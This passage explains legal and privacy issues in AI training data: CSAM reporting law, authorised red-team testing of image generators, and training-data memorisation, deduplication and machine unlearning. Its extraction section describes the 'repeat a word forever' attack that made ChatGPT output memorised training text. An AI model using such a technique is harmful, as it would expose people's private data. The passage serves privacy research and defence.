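Under US federal law, a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but it doesn't have to search for such material. A large provider that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time. Since a 2024 change in the law, providers must preserve the contents of a report for one year instead of 90 days, store them securely and limit access to them.

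Providers may keep the material for longer to reduce the spread of online child sexual exploitation. The law doesn't mention classifier training, so a company that relied on this wording to justify it would be taking a serious legal risk.

A company can detect abuse without building a collection of illegal images. It can compare uploads with hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known illegal images. Hashes can't be turned back into pictures. They don't work for new images, but a company can detect those by combining a classifier for sexual content with one that estimates age. Neither classifier has to train on illegal images. The company can also use a classifier built by a specialist organisation with legal access to the material, as OpenAI does.

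The US federal offence of possessing child sexual abuse material covers images and videos, not ordinary text. Holding a written request for a sexual story about a child is therefore usually legal in the United States, though the request may violate other laws or be evidence of real abuse. A company can generally train classifiers on such text if it protects any child the text might identify. Other countries have different laws, and the chat may also contain uploaded images.

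Testing raises the same problem as training. A red-teamer who gets an image generator to produce child sexual abuse material may have committed a crime by creating it. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce illegal images. The amendment is for authorised testing and would not give general permission to train on such images.

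### When a model repeats what it read

Training data raises privacy concerns because models sometimes repeat its text rather than keeping only general patterns. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 of them came from the training data, including one person's name and contact details.

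Chatbots can also reveal memorised training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes wrote out text from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages for about $200. OpenAI has since blocked this trick, but that doesn't remove the memorised text.

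Models are much more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A jailbreak that hundreds of people have copied is therefore more likely to be memorised than Lukas's single chat. But if Lukas writes about Anna every night, removing duplicate conversations may not help, because the chats all contain her name but are worded differently.

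Masking the loss on Lukas's messages gives Anna some protection, but less if the chatbot's reply also mentions her. Replacing her name in both his messages and the chatbot's replies before training is much safer.

Under the EDPB's opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because that data can remain absorbed in its parameters. To treat the model as anonymous, a regulator has to be satisfied that the chance of anyone getting personal data out of it is insignificant. California's privacy law has similarly made clear since 2025 that personal information can exist inside an AI system that is able to output it.

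### Why removal is difficult

A company can find and delete a user's chat in a database, but not in a model trained on it, because each training example slightly changes a very large number of parameters and later examples change them again. The only sure way to remove the chat's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is too expensive to do for each deletion request.

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper method. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that used it. With $k$ equal parts and $n$ deletion requests spread at random, the expected share of the models that need retraining is

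$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^n$$

If the training data is split into 20 parts and a separate model is trained on each, one deletion request requires retraining 5% of the models. If the company collects 100 requests before acting, it has to retrain about 99% of them, which eliminates most of the saving in computation. The method also suits small classifiers better than chatbots, because a large language model depends on learning from all its data together.

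Other methods adjust a finished model so that it no longer produces the unwanted information. They take much less computation but may only hide the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods. Those designed to preserve the model's general abilities left about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to remove. Storing the parameters less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run, raised this to 83%.

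A company can also use a filter to stop the chatbot if it starts to reveal Anna's illness. This would resemble what the Council's version of the Digital Omnibus requires when deletion is impossible. But the company then has to keep a record of what to block, and a filter for the name Anna Huber would also affect every other woman with that name. The filter also doesn't cover copies of the model that the company has already published.

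The EDPB suggests letting people report when a model repeats their personal data, so that the company can reproduce the problem and try to correct it. This helps people who discover the problem, but Anna probably never will, so her best protection is for the company to remove her details before training any model on the chat.
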